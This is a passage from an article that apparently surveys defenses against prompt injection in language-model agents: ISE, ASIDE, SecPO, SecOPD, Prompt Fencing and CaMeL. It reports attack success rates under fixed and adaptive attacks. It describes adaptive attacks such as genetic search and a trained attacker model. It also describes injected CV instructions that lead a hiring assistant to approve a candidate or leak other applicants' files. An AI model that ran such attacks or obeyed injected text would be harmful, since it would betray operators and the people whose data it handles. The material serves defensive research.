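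Zverev and colleagues trained six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions that contained no attacks, to isolate the effect of the design. The table shows average attack success. The first column covers models with reserved markers and a written explanation of which part of the input is data. The ISE averages come from the paper's results for individual models.

| Test | Markers only | ISE | ASIDE |
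|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, coding tasks | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ's attacks | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ's attacks, unfamiliar versions | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

ISE did much worse here than in Wu and colleagues' own tests. ASIDE helped, but unevenly. It lowered the success rate of StruQ's attacks on Mistral 7B from 33.4% to 9.6% but left the rate on Llama-2 7B almost unchanged.

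A simple classifier could tell data from instructions perfectly at the first layer of both designs. In later layers, ISE's advantage over an ordinary model mostly disappeared, while ASIDE's remained. Zverev and colleagues also tested an ASIDE model after giving injected instructions the unrotated vectors used for real ones. The model obeyed the injected instructions almost twice as often, although the text was identical. This is causal evidence, which the role-probe experiments lacked, but it applies only to models trained with the rotation.

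Attacks still succeed too often against ASIDE for it to work as a defense on its own, and Zverev and colleagues suggest combining it with other defenses. They tested it only in single-turn conversations, but agents would need it to work over many turns.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of the low attack success rates so far come from fixed attacks, but a real attacker can reword a failed attempt and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) used this kind of adaptive attack to get past published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

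In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) repeated one of these attacks, a genetic search that combines and refines successful injections. They also ran TAP and PISmith, which trains a separate attacking model against each defense. An attack with 800 tries counts as successful if any try works. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B.

| Attack | No defense | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
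| SEP, fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| SEP, genetic search, 800 tries | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| SEP, TAP, 800 tries | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| SEP, PISmith, 10 tries | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, genetic search, 800 tries | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

Against fixed attacks, Meta-SecAlign looks like a near-solution. Against adaptive ones, it is barely better than nothing.

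SecPO makes two changes to Meta-SecAlign. The first is to measure *D*₀, the original model's preference for the good answer, on the input with the injection removed. SecAlign measures it on the attacked input, where the original model often prefers the bad answer, so training can stop increasing the preference for the good answer too early. Wolf and colleagues' consistency training against retokenization uses a similar comparison with a frozen copy of the model.

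Suppose, for example, that β is 0.1 and *D*₀ is −20 on the attacked input but 40 on the clean one. Once training has raised *D* to 20, *m* is 4 for SecAlign and −2 for SecPO. The strength of the next training step is proportional to σ(−*m*), which is about 0.02 for SecAlign and 0.88 for SecPO, so SecPO's step is almost 50 times stronger on this example.

The second change is adversarial training, in which the target model trains on attacks designed to beat its current version. For each example, an attacking model proposes eight injections, another model scores how well they work, and the attacker uses the scores to write eight more. After 30 rounds, the target model trains on the best of the 240. This took 18 hours on 16 powerful GPUs for Llama-3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues then reused the attacks to train the larger Qwen model, with no noticeable loss on ordinary tasks.

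Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, got a similar improvement by grading each token of an answer. Models under attack often do the real task and then the attacker's. In one case, the model explained biodiversity and then added an irrelevant sentence about winter, following the injected instruction. A single grade for the whole answer doesn't show which part was wrong. SecOPD has the original model read the clean input and calculate how likely it would have been to write each token. The sentence about winter gets a low probability, so training discourages only that part.

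PISmith succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecOPD and 61.2% of the time against reinforcement learning that graded whole answers, in the style of OpenAI's IH-Challenge. SecOPD also trains the model to reason as if the injection weren't there, so operators who monitor its reasoning could lose a warning.

These are the most encouraging results for trained defenses, but the exact rates are uncertain. The genetic search on AgentDojo succeeded in seven of 80 cases (8.8%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%. Three papers from this overlapping group of researchers also report different rates for fixed SEP attacks on the same Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen3.6-27B: 2.9%, 6.4% and 28.9%. Different rules for judging success may explain part of the gap.

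Chen and colleagues also compared SecPO with commercial models on DTaP, a collection of 1,838 realistic agent tasks with fixed attacks. The attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against SecPO, 8.1% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. Each model ran in different agent software, so these rates don't reliably rank the models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

In 481 DTaP cases, the injection resembled the real task, as with an order to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis during a medical consultation. Attacks succeeded in 12.3% of these cases against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign. These figures are more relevant to the hiring assistant, because an order to approve a candidate is just as close to its normal work.

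Neither SecPO nor SecOPD helps if the application labels the CV as trusted. Chen and colleagues also exclude attackers who can use the model's weights, partly because such attacks produce strings that are unreadable and so easy to filter. But they published the weights, so an operator who deploys this exact model can't assume attackers lack them.

### Signatures and restricted actions

In *Prompt Fencing*, a gateway checks the signed label on each segment of a prompt and rejects the prompt if any signature is invalid. A candidate who types a closing tag and a new "trusted" segment has no key to sign it with, so the forgery never reaches the model. Creating and checking the signatures took about 0.22 seconds in total.

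In tests with models from two providers, injections succeeded in 260 of 300 cases without fences and in none of 300 with them. The models had no training on fences, so the prompt explained how to treat them. Since the models didn't verify the signatures themselves, the improvement must have come from the labels and the explanation. An ordinary instruction inside the CV still passes the gateway, because the CV has a valid signature as untrusted content. Whether the model obeys that instruction depends on the same learned habits as before, and explanations in prompts have often worked poorly. In the StruQ tests, 83% of the strongest handwritten attacks succeeded despite a written warning not to follow instructions in the data.

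Within a single application, separate encoding already prevents forged boundaries, so signatures add little. They are more useful when several services or companies pass segments to one another, because the final recipient can then rely on labels it didn't write.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, doesn't rely on the model to respect the boundary. In the hiring assistant, one model would see only the recruiter's request and write a plan in a restricted form of Python, while a second would read the CV but couldn't choose actions. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains, the system labels each value with its source and checks those labels before every tool call. Hidden text in the CV could still inflate the candidate's score, but it couldn't add a step that emails the other applicants' files to someone. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing Python with a smaller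 language because features such as exceptions make it hard to guarantee where information flows. This applies LangSec's first principle to plans. Under CaMeL, the assistant completes fewer tasks, especially when the right next step depends on what a document asks for. The organizers of the 2026 NeurIPS workshop *Foundations of Language Model Security* write that existing designs with security guarantees tend to make systems less useful, and that nobody yet knows whether this is unavoidable.
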